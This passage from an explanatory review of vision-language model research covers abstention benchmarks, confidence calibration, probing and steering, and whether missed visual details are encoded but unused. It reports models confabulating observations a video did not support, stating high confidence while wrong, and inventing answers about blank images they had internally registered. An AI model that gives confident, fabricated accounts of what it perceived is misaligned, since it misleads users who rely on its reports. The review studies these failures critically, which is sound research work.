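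Permission to abstain made little difference on some tasks. When a video stopped before the balls in a pachinko machine had landed, the models abstained 1.3% of the time on average with the standard prompt and 6.6% with permission. When asked whether a block would slide off, they went from 0% to 3.8%. Pramono and colleagues suggest this is because counting a few balls looks easy and models have strong priors about blocks.

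### Nonsense is easier to spot than a gap in the evidence

The models were better at rejecting impossible questions than at detecting when a video lacked the answer. Pramono and colleagues report that the difference was typically about fourfold. For scenes with unpredictable outcomes, it was 3- to 25-fold for the Gemini and Qwen models and up to 197-fold for one version of GPT-5.

The largest of these ratios are unreliable. The 197 comes from GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, which abstained on 14.6% of the impossible questions and 0.1% of the cut-off videos in an early version of the benchmark. The researchers later corrected faulty items and reran the videos, and the same model abstained on 6.1% of the cut-off ones, which would lower the ratio to about 2.4. But they didn't rerun the impossible questions, and OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, so the new ratio isn't reliable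 either.

The direction of the difference is more certain. In the scenes with unpredictable outcomes, all 16 models abstained more often on the impossible questions, whichever run of the videos is used. In the scenes with a hidden outcome, where the researchers reran both kinds of question, 14 of the 16 models did. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which the difference was a few points at most.

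This is what one would expect if models mostly detect unanswerable questions from their wording. The wording alone shows that a question about the weight of a colour has no answer. When a video stops too early, the question is sensible, so the model has to detect that the video lacks the information needed to answer it.

### What the wrong answers contain

Pramono and colleagues use "confabulation" for any failure to abstain on a void. They took about 100 such failures from each of six models, had Claude Opus 4.6 classify them, and checked a sample of its classifications against those of two human annotators. Depending on the model, 87% to 99% of the replies contained at least one observation that the video did not support.

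In one video that completely hid an object's motion, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the object entering from the right at one second, hitting the left wall at 3.2 seconds and bouncing back. It then answered that the object reached the wall.

Most replies described something as seen in the video rather than offering an honest guess, such as that the ball would probably have gone left. A guess would still count as a failure to abstain, but it would not mislead anyone about what the video showed. Only 0% to 9% of replies conceded that the answer could not be determined and then gave one anyway. The true share is probably higher, because the classifier missed most of the replies of this kind that human annotators found.

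Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.292 with reasoning turned on and 0.199 without it. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL scored 0.180, lower than the ordinary version's 0.246. In 24% of the reasoning version's sampled failures, its reasoning included doubts that were missing from its answer. Pramono and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded fluent, committed reasoning and did not penalise speculation, but they did not test this.

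### Does the model know?

Pramono and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is "expressive, not perceptual", meaning that the models detect that the evidence is missing but do not report it. The effect of the extra sentence supports this, since a model that could not tell which videos lacked the evidence would be unlikely to abstain on the right ones. The researchers also used probes to look for this distinction inside three open models.

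A probe can separate void videos from controls by detecting visible differences between them rather than the model's uncertainty about its answer. For example, if every void video contains a wall and no control does, a probe that detects walls will separate them perfectly. When the researchers trained and tested a probe on the same part of the benchmark, it reached an AUROC of 1.0 from the first layer, which they attribute to visible differences between the videos.

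They therefore trained the probe on one part and tested it on another. These are some of the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Trained on voids with | Tested on voids with | AUROC | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a hidden outcome | an early ending | 0.757 | 9 |
| an early ending | a hidden outcome | 0.882 | 9 |
| a hidden outcome | a nonsensical question | 0.913 | 9 |
| a nonsensical question | a hidden outcome | 0.860 | 2 |
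| a nonsensical question | a question about an unobservable detail | 0.573 | 20 |

The third row is the best evidence against the objection about walls. In each test pair, the void and the control use the same video, so a probe that detected only walls would score 0.5.

The researchers also repeated the test using only voids where the model had answered. The scores for Qwen3-VL-8B fell only slightly, to averages of 0.72 to 0.82 for the different kinds of transfer, so the probes were detecting more than whether the model was about to abstain.

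The results also call for caution because, for each row, the researchers report whichever of the 37 layers scored best on the test data. The two groups are so easy to separate that even an arbitrary direction might separate them well at some layer, so 0.5 is too low a baseline. The researchers did check that probes trained on shuffled labels score about 0.5, but only for probes trained and tested on the same part. The low score in the last row does show that choosing the best layer doesn't guarantee a good result.

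It is also odd that one of the best results comes from layer 2, where the model has barely begun to combine the question with the video and so is unlikely to have detected that the evidence is insufficient. The researchers dismiss early-layer results within one part of the benchmark for much the same reason, which seems to apply here too.

The signal is also stronger when the obstruction is more obvious. A simpler classifier, applied to the activations of a late layer, caught 89% of the voids in which something went behind a wall, 34% of those with a tunnel exit, and 7% of those with tumbling dice. Yet a die that has not landed leaves the question just as open as a wall does. If the classifier detected the model's doubt, the model must have had very little doubt about the dice. The pattern is easy to explain if the classifier instead detected features of the scene.

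Probes trained on nonsensical questions have a similar problem with wording. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) studied language models without images and found that, on one common test, a classifier that only counted the words in each question could predict whether it was answerable with an AUROC of 0.87. When probes had to transfer between sets of questions built in different ways, their scores fell from 0.97–0.99 to 0.64–0.76. They still detected something beyond the wording, but much less than the original scores suggested.

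He and Chen's photographs are a cleaner test, because classifiers that used only the question or only the image did no better than chance on VAD-R. A direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-3B still separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90. He and Chen had found this direction while asking the model whether questions were answerable, and it worked almost as well when the model was answering them. This is fairly good evidence that the model represents whether the image shows the answer, even when its reply does not reflect this.

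### Pushing a model towards abstaining

Pramono and colleagues tested whether the signal that the probes detected affects the model's replies. They used a technique called steering, adding the average difference between the activations for voids and controls to the model's activations while it answered questions from another part of the benchmark.

When the prompt allowed Qwen3-VL-8B to say "I don't know", adding this direction raised its abstention on answerable controls from 11% to 54%, and subtracting it lowered abstention on the voids from 67% to 32%. With the standard prompt, adding it raised abstention on controls only from 0% to 1%, while subtracting it still lowered abstention on the voids from 10% to 4%. The researchers infer that the standard prompt keeps the internal signal from making the model say "I don't know". This effect was partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA, which limits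 the conclusion.

The steering results are better evidence against the wall objection than the probes are. One of the directions came from pairs with identical videos but different questions, so it can't represent a wall. When the researchers added it during the scenes with unpredictable outcomes, Qwen abstained on all of the controls, up from 18%.

Pramono and colleagues acknowledge that it may represent something more general than missing evidence, such as a tendency to hedge. A model that declines to describe a plainly visible outcome has been pushed into abstaining without becoming less certain of the answer. They also note that they did not trace how abstention arises without intervention.

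Even steering in a random direction can look selective. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that, in three language models steered without images, every direction, including a random one, turned uncertain errors into abstentions more easily than confident errors. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an arbitrary push seems not to be enough, because an equally strong push along the direction from the cut-off videos raised abstention in the hidden-outcome scenes only from 0% to 2%. In LLaVA, the two families of directions had similar effects, raising abstention from 19% to 54% and from 13% to 47%, so it is harder to rule out that an arbitrary push is enough.

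In Qwen, the directions for hidden outcomes and early endings are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.05, which suggests that the model has no single signal for insufficient evidence. Hasanov and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different LLaVA model. They strengthened internal features associated with abstaining, which helped most when the image did not match the question or the options did not fit the question, and less when the right option was missing. They conclude that no single signal governs abstention.

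The evidence supports a narrower claim than Pramono and colleagues make. Models often detect that something is missing, especially when an obstacle is in plain view, but answer anyway. With the pachinko balls, permission to abstain barely helped, so the models may well not have detected that anything was missing. The dice results are less clear. Permission raised abstention from 6.1% to 24.4%, so the models apparently detected the gap in some videos, but they still answered in about three quarters of all the dice videos.

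### The dice that models could not read

The models may have a true blind spot in the answerable half of the benchmark. In the controls with tumbling dice, the video shows the dice after they have landed, and the model has to name the colour of the top face. The models averaged 25.5%, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the six colours.

The models were wrong about three times in four, yet they abstained on only 1.8% of these videos with the standard prompt and 6.0% when allowed to say "I don't know". These figures come from the early version of the benchmark, in which some questions did not make clear which die they meant. The die faces are also small, so people might find some of the questions hard too. Even so, the models rarely indicated that they could not do the task.

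TRAPSBench counts every abstention on a control as a mistake, even when the model could not have answered correctly. This is sensible in a test of whether models detect missing evidence, but a better score does not necessarily mean that a model is better at recognising what it can see.

A benchmark that rewards that knowledge needs a different answer key for each model. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) made such keys for photographs of food. A model was supposed to abstain on a photograph if the right dish was not its first choice and ten further attempts all failed. For VizWiz, the paper used the existing human labels, which are the same for every model. Under the food standard, a model would be right to abstain on a die it repeatedly misread.

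## Does a model's confidence fall when it sees badly?

The models that misread the tumbling dice in TRAPSBench almost never abstained. But a model that answers could still report low confidence or spread its probabilities over several answers. A user or a program could then pick out the answers that need checking.

### How researchers obtain a confidence

Researchers get a stated confidence by asking the model for one. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) required Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to return a number between 0 and 1 with each answer about a video. Other studies use scales from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 10. The model writes this number as text, like the rest of its reply, so it may not match the probabilities behind the answer.

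Answer probabilities are harder to get because outsiders can't always see them. Ortiz put the same multiple-choice questions to Gemini again, asked for a single letter from A to E, and looked up the probability of each letter. Some probability always goes to other text, so Ortiz rescaled the five probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, if A has 54% and the other four letters share 36%, A's answer probability is 54/90, or 60%.

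An open answer such as "8:18" consists of several pieces, each with its own probability. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, took the geometric mean of these probabilities:

s = exp((1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Suppose a model answers "8:18", giving 90% to "8", 100% to the colon and 50% to "18". The whole answer has a probability of 45%, but the geometric mean of the three probabilities is 77%, partly because the colon was certain. Long replies contain many such predictable pieces, so the average over a whole reply can be high even if the model gave a low probability to the one number that mattered.

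### Calibration error, and what an average hides

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of answers in group b, and n is the total. If a model reads ten clocks at 90% confidence and gets six right, the gap is 30 points and the ECE is 0.30. If it reads ten more at 50% confidence and gets five right, the second group has no gap, and the ECE for all twenty falls to 0.15. The formula uses only the size of each gap, not its direction, so ten readings at 30% confidence with six right would also give 0.30, although that model would be underconfident.

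A low ECE can hide a blind spot. In this invented example, a model states 80% confidence on every question.

| Questions | Number | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 80 | 72 (90%) | confidence 10 points too low |
| Clocks | 20 | 8 (40%) | confidence 40 points too high |
| All | 100 | 80 (80%) | none |

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the stated confidence of OpenAI's o3 on IsoBench, a test in four subject areas. With images, o3's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.037 overall but 0.162 on games, 0.094 on science and 0.088 on mathematics. The overall error is lower than in three of the four subjects, which suggests that overconfidence in some subjects and underconfidence in others cancelled out. The ECE doesn't show which subjects o3 was overconfident in.

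Most of the other models were clearly overconfident. On MathVision, a set of math problems with diagrams, GPT-4.1 was right 43.0% of the time and had an ECE of 0.535. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence must have averaged about 97%.

IsoBench also presents the same problem either as an image or as text, so it tests fairly directly whether confidence falls when a model sees badly. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.008 with text and 0.353 with images, and GPT-4.1 had 0.007 with text and 0.111 with images. The models solved the text versions easily and did noticeably worse with images, but their confidence evidently didn't fall accordingly. o3 was the exception, with an ECE of 0.075 with text and 0.088 with images. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

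### Making the picture worse

Another approach is to degrade an image step by step and check whether confidence falls along with accuracy. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, added increasing noise to the part of an image that held the key information. Accuracy fell sharply, while confidence barely moved. They describe this confidence as self-reported in one place, but they calculated it from probabilities averaged over the whole response. Much of a response is grammar and arithmetic that a model can predict whether or not the picture is clear, so this average may be a poor measure of how sure the model was of what it had to read.

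*MedQ-Deg* (2026) reports the same pattern for medical images. Every model it tested was overconfident, and the gap between confidence and performance widened as image quality fell.

Ortiz tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions about short videos, once with up to 18 frames from each video and once with only 6. The model's median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, and the average fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

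The 67% drop in frames did little harm. The error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%, so accuracy fell by about four points, and average confidence fell by about three. A calibrated model's confidence should follow its accuracy, not the number of frames, which is what Ortiz compares it with. A user who accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.71 would have seen about the same error rate in both conditions (9.4% and 9.3%), though the model reached that threshold on 53.7% of questions instead of 63.7%. Even in Ortiz's main example of overconfidence, a question about how one dog holds another down, the model's confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.70 when it got the answer wrong.

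The results for answer probability fit Ortiz's conclusion somewhat better. When Gemini received frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but its average answer probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. This is modest evidence, because a five-point drop is about 15 questions out of 300 and the result comes from one older model.

### The Visual Insensitivity Gap

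A model's confidence can't reflect how well it sees the relevant part of a picture if that part has no effect on its output. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured how often this happens in six open models. For each question, software located the relevant object and blurred it. Zhang then compared the model's probabilities for the next piece of its reply with and without the blur:

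VSI = KL( f(· | x, q) ‖ f(· | x_σ, q) )

Here x is the image, x_σ is the blurred version, q is the question and f is the model's output distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Zhang counts an answer as insensitive if this index is below 0.05. Between 40% and 97% of answers were insensitive, depending on the model and the test.

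The models didn't necessarily ignore the picture in all those cases. In a check with Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the whole image left only about 6% of answers insensitive. A blurred object may still be recognisable, or the rest of the scene may reveal what it is. The software also had trouble finding the right region in charts and diagrams, which are common in the test where the rates were typically highest.

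Less sensitive answers aren't always less accurate. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of its least sensitive fifth of answers wrong and none of its most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, which tests basic visual details, it got 15.0% of the least sensitive fifth wrong and 25.0% of the most sensitive fifth.

The most worrying answers are both insensitive and confidently wrong. Zhang shows six questions that three models all got wrong with an answer probability above 99% and an index below 0.01. The models denied that visible objects were there or misread colours, and blurring the evidence made almost no difference. These answers nearly meet the criterion for confabulation, and no threshold on answer probability would catch them. But Zhang picked the six as illustrations, so they don't show how common such errors are.

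Zhang calculated an AUROC for each model and test to measure how well answer probability generally separates right answers from wrong ones. The averages here are simple means of those AUROCs.

| Test | Lowest of six models | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is the object there?) | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| MMVP (basic visual details) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| HallusionBench (illusions and charts) | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

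Answer probability is a fairly useful signal of whether a model is right about an object being present, but it is not much better than chance on the other two tests, which are closer to the blind spots in reading clocks and counting. It was still the best signal in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and test, ahead of stated confidence and Zhang's index.

Even the result for object presence may not hold for harder questions. Zhang reports an AUROC of 0.80 for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) reports only 0.54 for the same model on the adversarial part of POPE, which is designed to provoke false answers.

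### Confidence and the reasoning before it

Many models now write out what they see and how they reason before they answer. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the models' stated confidence hardly depends on this text. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL models of four and eight billion parameters, before and after training with *VL-Calibration* (2026), a method that teaches a model to report separate confidences in its vision and its reasoning.

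The researchers split each response into a description of the image, a chain of reasoning and an answer. They then swapped one part for a different version and asked for the confidence again. The table shows how often the smaller model's confidence stayed nearly the same, which they defined as a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Part replaced | Before calibration training | After |
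|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The increase after training is probably exaggerated. The trained model gives two confidences, and the researchers averaged the changes in both. If a new description of the image changes only the visual confidence, as it arguably should, averaging halves the measured change. The larger model's figures for the description of the image rose much less, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

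A more direct test inserted a single error, such as a wrong count or colour in the description. Errors lowered confidence by an average of 6 points in the smaller untrained model and 8 in the larger one, across all three parts. Errors in the description had the least effect. Hiding all the reasoning lowered the untrained models' confidence by 4 and 8 points but raised the trained models' confidence by 1 to 2 points.

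Yang and colleagues also looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck". Confidence did not consistently drop after them, and in one example a model corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer and reported a confidence of 9 out of 10. These results are weaker evidence, because a model that finds and fixes a mistake has good reason to become more confident.

The training made confidence more useful. It cut the average ECE from 0.43 to 0.12 in the smaller model and from 0.40 to 0.08 in the larger one, and raised the AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.77 in both. Confidence can therefore predict errors without depending much on the written reasoning. The models still had the question and the image when the reasoning was hidden, so they may have learned to judge how hard a problem looks. That would help with difficult geometry, which makes up much of the test material, but less with images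 that don't look hard, such as a clock or a dog with five legs.

*VL-Calibration*'s review of 1,000 samples supports this. The main source of confident wrong answers was visual detail that the model had misperceived or made up, although the review counted any confidence above 40% as "confident".

### Clocks, counts and text

There are few direct measurements of confidence on the tasks where blind spots are best documented, and there seem to be none for clocks. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) records the models' answers but not how confident they were. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 10:10 for 72.88% of real clock photographs, and GPT-5 did so for more than 20%, even though the researchers had avoided collecting any that showed this time.

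Mann and colleagues report that when three small open models counted objects, they often gave more than 90% probability to a number that was off by one. LLaVA-1.5 counted four baseball players in a picture of three, with a probability of 92%. The researchers add that asking for several answers often exposes the uncertainty, because the model switches between "Three" and "Four". That can't easily happen with the baseball picture, because their sampling method keeps only the likeliest options that together reach 90%. A word with 92% would come up every time unless an earlier part of the reply changed.

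Models' stated confidence in their counts has hardly been better. In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) tested GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision on counting and other difficult questions about Japanese scenes and found them overconfident most of the time.

*Counting Circuits* (2026) is a rare report of hedging. It notes that models often hesitated to give an exact number when objects were blurred, crowded or partly hidden. The researchers therefore asked yes-or-no questions about particular numbers, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes to a run of neighbouring ones. A model can evidently estimate a number roughly and, at least sometimes, avoid claiming more precision. But blur and crowding are visible in the picture, so the models may have been responding to how the picture looks rather than to their own difficulty with it.

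There is more evidence for text. Yao and colleagues tested two open models on four sets of questions about text in documents, charts, street scenes and videos. They measured how often each kind of confidence led to keeping a correct answer or withholding a wrong one. The first row, calculated from their results, shows the score for always keeping answers or always withholding them, whichever was higher on that test.

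| Basis for the decision | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None (same decision every time) | 55% | 57% |
| Model told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 43% | 50% |
| Model's rating of its answer, from 1 to 5 | 60% | 46% |
| Answer probability | 67% | 66% |

Answer probability helped somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own confidence ratings were of little use, and Gemma's were worse than having none. Qwen almost never said "I don't know", although it scored only 34% to 53% on the four tests. Answer probability worked better for PaliGemma, one of the models that Mann and colleagues studied, on text in photographs, where it had an AUROC of 0.86.

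Current commercial models differ widely. In Vohra and Xu's test, Claude's wrong answers about lost details mostly came with low confidence, while Gemini's were often confident.

### What a confident tone tells the user

Most replies don't include a confidence score, so the user can judge a model's confidence only by its tone. Fluent wording is no evidence that the model has read the image correctly. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic texts and had five open models transcribe the altered versions. All five reproduced the displayed text less faithfully than traditional text-recognition programs did, and such models can produce fluent text that the page doesn't support.

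How much a confident tone should count depends on how often the model uses the same tone when it is wrong. Suppose a model reads 40% of clocks correctly, and sounds sure in 95% of its right readings and 90% of its wrong ones. The chance that a confident reading is right is then

0.40 × 0.95 / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.90) ≈ 41%

which is barely more than the 40% the user could have assumed before reading the reply. A hedged reading would be right only 25% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why a hedge can be worth heeding even when its absence means almost nothing.

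A model's stated confidence can be more trustworthy if someone has checked it on the same kind of question. In Ortiz's study, Gemini was right 91% of the time when it stated a confidence of 0.9 or higher, compared with 76% overall. That result is a reason to trust a stated confidence of 0.9 on a similar question about a short video, but not on a question about a wall clock.

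## Is the missed detail absent from the model, or present and unused?

When a model reads 3:40 as 8:18, its visual tokens may not encode where the hands point, or they may encode it and the language model may fail to use it. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, but the model has different grounds for doubting it.

If a clock at 3:40 and a clock at 3:50 produce identical visual tokens, the language model can't use those tokens to distinguish a right reading from a wrong one. It could still warn that it often misreads clocks this small, but it couldn't identify this particular reading as wrong. If the tokens do contain the directions of the hands, a later step could in principle detect that the wrong answer conflicts with them. Fixing this second problem calls for changes to the language model, rather than the larger image or better encoder needed when the detail is missing.

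### Reading visual tokens as words

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many errors are of each kind. It tested two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on multiple-choice questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs.

The last step of a language model normally turns its activations into a score for every word it could write next. To find out what the visual tokens contained, the researchers applied this step to them at every layer, ranking the whole vocabulary for each token. For tokens from a white plate, the top words from the middle layers onwards included "plate", "white" and "round". In these models, the visual tokens come before the question and can't use information from anything after them, so the rankings depend only on the picture.

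For a yellow car, the researchers took each token from the car's part of the image and calculated the share of other colour words that ranked below "yellow". If "yellow" came 40th in the vocabulary, "red" 12th, "blue" 90th and "green" 300th, the score would be two thirds. Averaging over the car's tokens gives one score per layer, and a probe combines these scores to decide whether there is evidence for yellow. A second probe looks for evidence of the car itself, and the researchers counted the evidence as present only if both probes gave a positive result. The best combination had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen against human labels.

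### From a probe to a share of errors

The probes found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Probes make mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated bounds using two altered versions of each picture, one with noise added to the object and one with everything around the object blurred.

Take 100 errors, with invented numbers. The probe finds evidence in 80 and misses it in 20. After the researchers add noise, it misses it in 50. They assume that the probe misses at least this often when the evidence was never there, which here means at least half the time. If x errors lack the evidence, at least x/2 of them are among the 20 misses, so x is at most 40. At least 60 of the 100 errors must then come from unused evidence. In general,

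lower bound = 1 − m / m_noise

where m is the share of errors in which the probe misses the evidence, and m_noise is the same share after adding noise. The upper bound works in a similar way. If the probe finds evidence in 90 of the 100 pictures with blurred surroundings, the researchers assume that it finds at least 90% of the evidence that is really there. At most 80/0.9, or about 89, of the errors can then have it.

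The actual lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. They depend on the assumption about misses, which for LLaVA means the probe gives a false alarm in at most about 31% of the errors where the evidence is absent. The true rate may be higher. A token that the model recognises as part of a banana might rank "yellow" highly because bananas are usually yellow, even if the token carries no information about this banana's colour. Noise that makes the banana hard to recognise would prevent this false alarm, so the noisy pictures would understate how often such false alarms happen in ordinary pictures.

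The right answer can also score well without ranking first. A correct colour that always came second among the 11 options would still beat nine of the other ten, so tokens that favour the model's wrong answer could be mistaken for evidence for the right one. Some errors may not be visual, because the shape questions have only five options and the answer key counts octagonal objects as "triangular".

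In a separate test, the researchers increased the models' attention to the object's visual tokens about sevenfold. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each token draws on the others. The increase corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence, and 12% of the other errors. It also made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong. The difference in correction rates supports the diagnosis, since extra attention can't help a model use evidence that isn't there. But about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so too little attention to the object can't be the whole explanation.

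Both models have only about seven billion parameters, and colour, material and shape are not the details that multimodal models are best known for missing. Veikherman and colleagues point out that counting would require a way to separate the objects, and that finding a cat and a dog doesn't establish which is on the left. Clocks would be harder still for this method, because no single word describes a hand's angle and the hand can cross several image patches. Shape, which depends on an object's outline, was already the hardest of the three attributes for the probe.

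### The encoder without the language model

Researchers can also take an answer straight from the vision encoder and compare it with the whole model's answer. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) did this on six tasks that need little outside knowledge. In low-level matching, for example, one photograph has a marked point, and another of the same scene has four candidates for that point. To get the encoder's answer, the researchers chose the candidate whose patch was numerically most similar to the marked one. They then put the question to a full model built on the same encoder, once with the photographs and once with a blank image.

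The table shows the share of right answers with CLIP, a widely used encoder.

| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same point in two photos of a scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Match the same body part or car part | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Say which of two objects is nearer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
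| Match an artistic style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Find the odd object out | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

Except on artistic style, the model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one, or better. The direct comparison still worked when repeated on the visual tokens after the connector and through most of the language model, so the information had not disappeared along the way. Fine-tuning the language model helped more on most tasks than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector.

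The comparison favours the encoder, though, because the researchers' program was given the patches to compare, while the model had to find the labelled points in the pictures. For the question about distance, the researchers also trained an extra network on depth data. Still, Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL showed the same kind of drop, so it was not limited to these research models.

*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar result for the slant of textured surfaces, a task closer to judging the angle of a clock hand. Models judge slant poorly, but simple probes on the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B accounted for 98.8% of the variation in one measure of slant and 82.8% in another. The paper places the bottleneck at the interface between vision and language. The probes used an average over all of an image's visual tokens, which suits a surface better than a thin hand on a small clock.

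### Looking at the right place

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, examined the models' attention for signs of unused evidence. They used questions for which people had marked the part of the image that contains the answer. The models attended mostly to the text in the early layers, but in the deeper layers they attended much more to the marked region than to the rest of the image, even when they answered wrongly.

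A model could direct all its attention to the kitchen clock and still be unable to read it, because the tokens it receives don't show the minute hand. For many errors, the finding rules out the explanation that the model was looking elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the model had the information it needed to answer correctly.

Liu and colleagues then used the attention to highlight the relevant region in the image and asked the question again. Accuracy improved for LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. This shows that the models can often locate the evidence. It is weaker proof that the original tokens contained the answer, because the encoder had to process a changed image.

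### Registering a blank image

The studies discussed so far test whether a detail is in the activations. *To See or To Please* tests only whether the model registers that the image is blank. Its probes could tell blank images from real ones almost perfectly, but its main results come from the models' outputs. The researchers asked nine open models 1,000 questions each, once with the real image and once with a black one, and sorted the 9,000 question-model pairs into four groups.

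| With a black image in place of the real one | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The model registers it, and declines to answer or says the image is blank | 47.8% |
| The model registers it and its output changes, but it invents an answer | 28.1% |
| The model registers it, but its output hardly changes | 18.6% |
| The model does not register it | 5.6% |

"Registers" means that a statement such as "The image is completely black" became at least about 4.5 times as likely per token. The researchers call the second group visual sycophancy, though nobody pressured the models. That group's share depends on how large a change in output they required, and ranged from 14.7% to 35.8% with other thresholds.

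Earlier versions of the paper put the figure at 75.9%. They tested whether the model's own reply was more probable than a fixed refusal, which is true of almost any reply, including a refusal worded differently. As a result, they counted 4,299 refusals as inventions. The corrected version withdraws the claim that models hardly ever refuse.

Two people read a sample of replies from the second group and agreed that 20 of 25 gave no sign that the image was blank. Pixtral-12B's replies fell into this group for 71.8% of questions, compared with 3.9% and 0.9% for the two Qwen3-VL models. Larger models within a generation were not safer, since the share rose from 25.5% for the small Qwen2.5-VL model to 40.1% for the large one.

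A model can therefore register a problem with its input without mentioning it. But the researchers say their probes don't show that the model has encoded the answer to the question, or that it uses what the probes detect.

### Detail that never reaches the language model

Some detail is lost earlier, as Vohra and Xu showed with small letters and the AllSpark Team showed with striped patterns. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues also report an exception to their general finding. When InternVL's encoder could not do a task well, the whole model couldn't either.

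The share of errors due to unused evidence must therefore depend on the pictures. When Veikherman and colleagues increased the noise on the objects from none to 90%, LLaVA's error rate rose from 39.2% to 74.7%, and the share of the original errors in which the probes found evidence fell from 86.5% to 10.4%. Most errors will come from unused evidence when the objects are reasonably clear, and from missing evidence when the details are tiny labels in huge photographs. The 84.4% figure describes one model on one set of pictures and can't be applied to small text.

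The answer also depends on the kind of detail. Takishita, Gala and colleagues found in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that CLIP encoders, despite their known limitations, give the language model information about meaning that it can read directly. But an encoder can clearly represent that an object is a clock without representing the time it shows.

### What a probe proves

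A person can read the right time in the photograph, but giving a model the photograph doesn't show that the time is present in the model. A successful probe is stronger evidence, because a simple classifier can use only information that is already fairly accessible. But the classifier may have help that the model doesn't have, or may succeed for a reason unrelated to what the photograph shows.

When the task is matching shapes across two images, a probe can get help that the model doesn't. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), Qwen3-VL-2B matched squiggles with 29.0% accuracy, while a probe on its activations scored 74.2%. The probe compared activations at the shapes' locations, which the researchers supplied. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhaoning Zhang (2026) tested a similar task and found that this kind of comparison was almost perfect even at the encoder's output. The matching shapes were identical down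 to the pixel, so the result reflected the pictures more than the model.

Zhang then trained a probe that used only the activations at the position from which the model gives its answer. The gap shrank to 5 points for the small model, which got 31% right against the probe's 36%. For Qwen3-VL-8B it was still 23 points, at 41% against 64%. So the small model's apparent hidden knowledge was mostly an effect of giving the earlier probe the right location, while the larger model's seems to be real.

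A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Genpei Zhang, 2026) applied the vocabulary reading to the position where a model is about to answer a question from POPE, which asks whether an object is present. The right answer was the top-ranked word at some middle layer in 74.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors, 91.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, and 68.5% of InternVL3-8B's.

The models could answer only yes or no. When a model wrongly said no, a middle layer had favoured yes in 95% to 100% of cases. When it wrongly said yes, a middle layer had favoured no in fewer than 5%. This pattern could mean that the models detected the object and then lost that information, but middle layers that leaned towards yes whatever the picture showed would also produce it.

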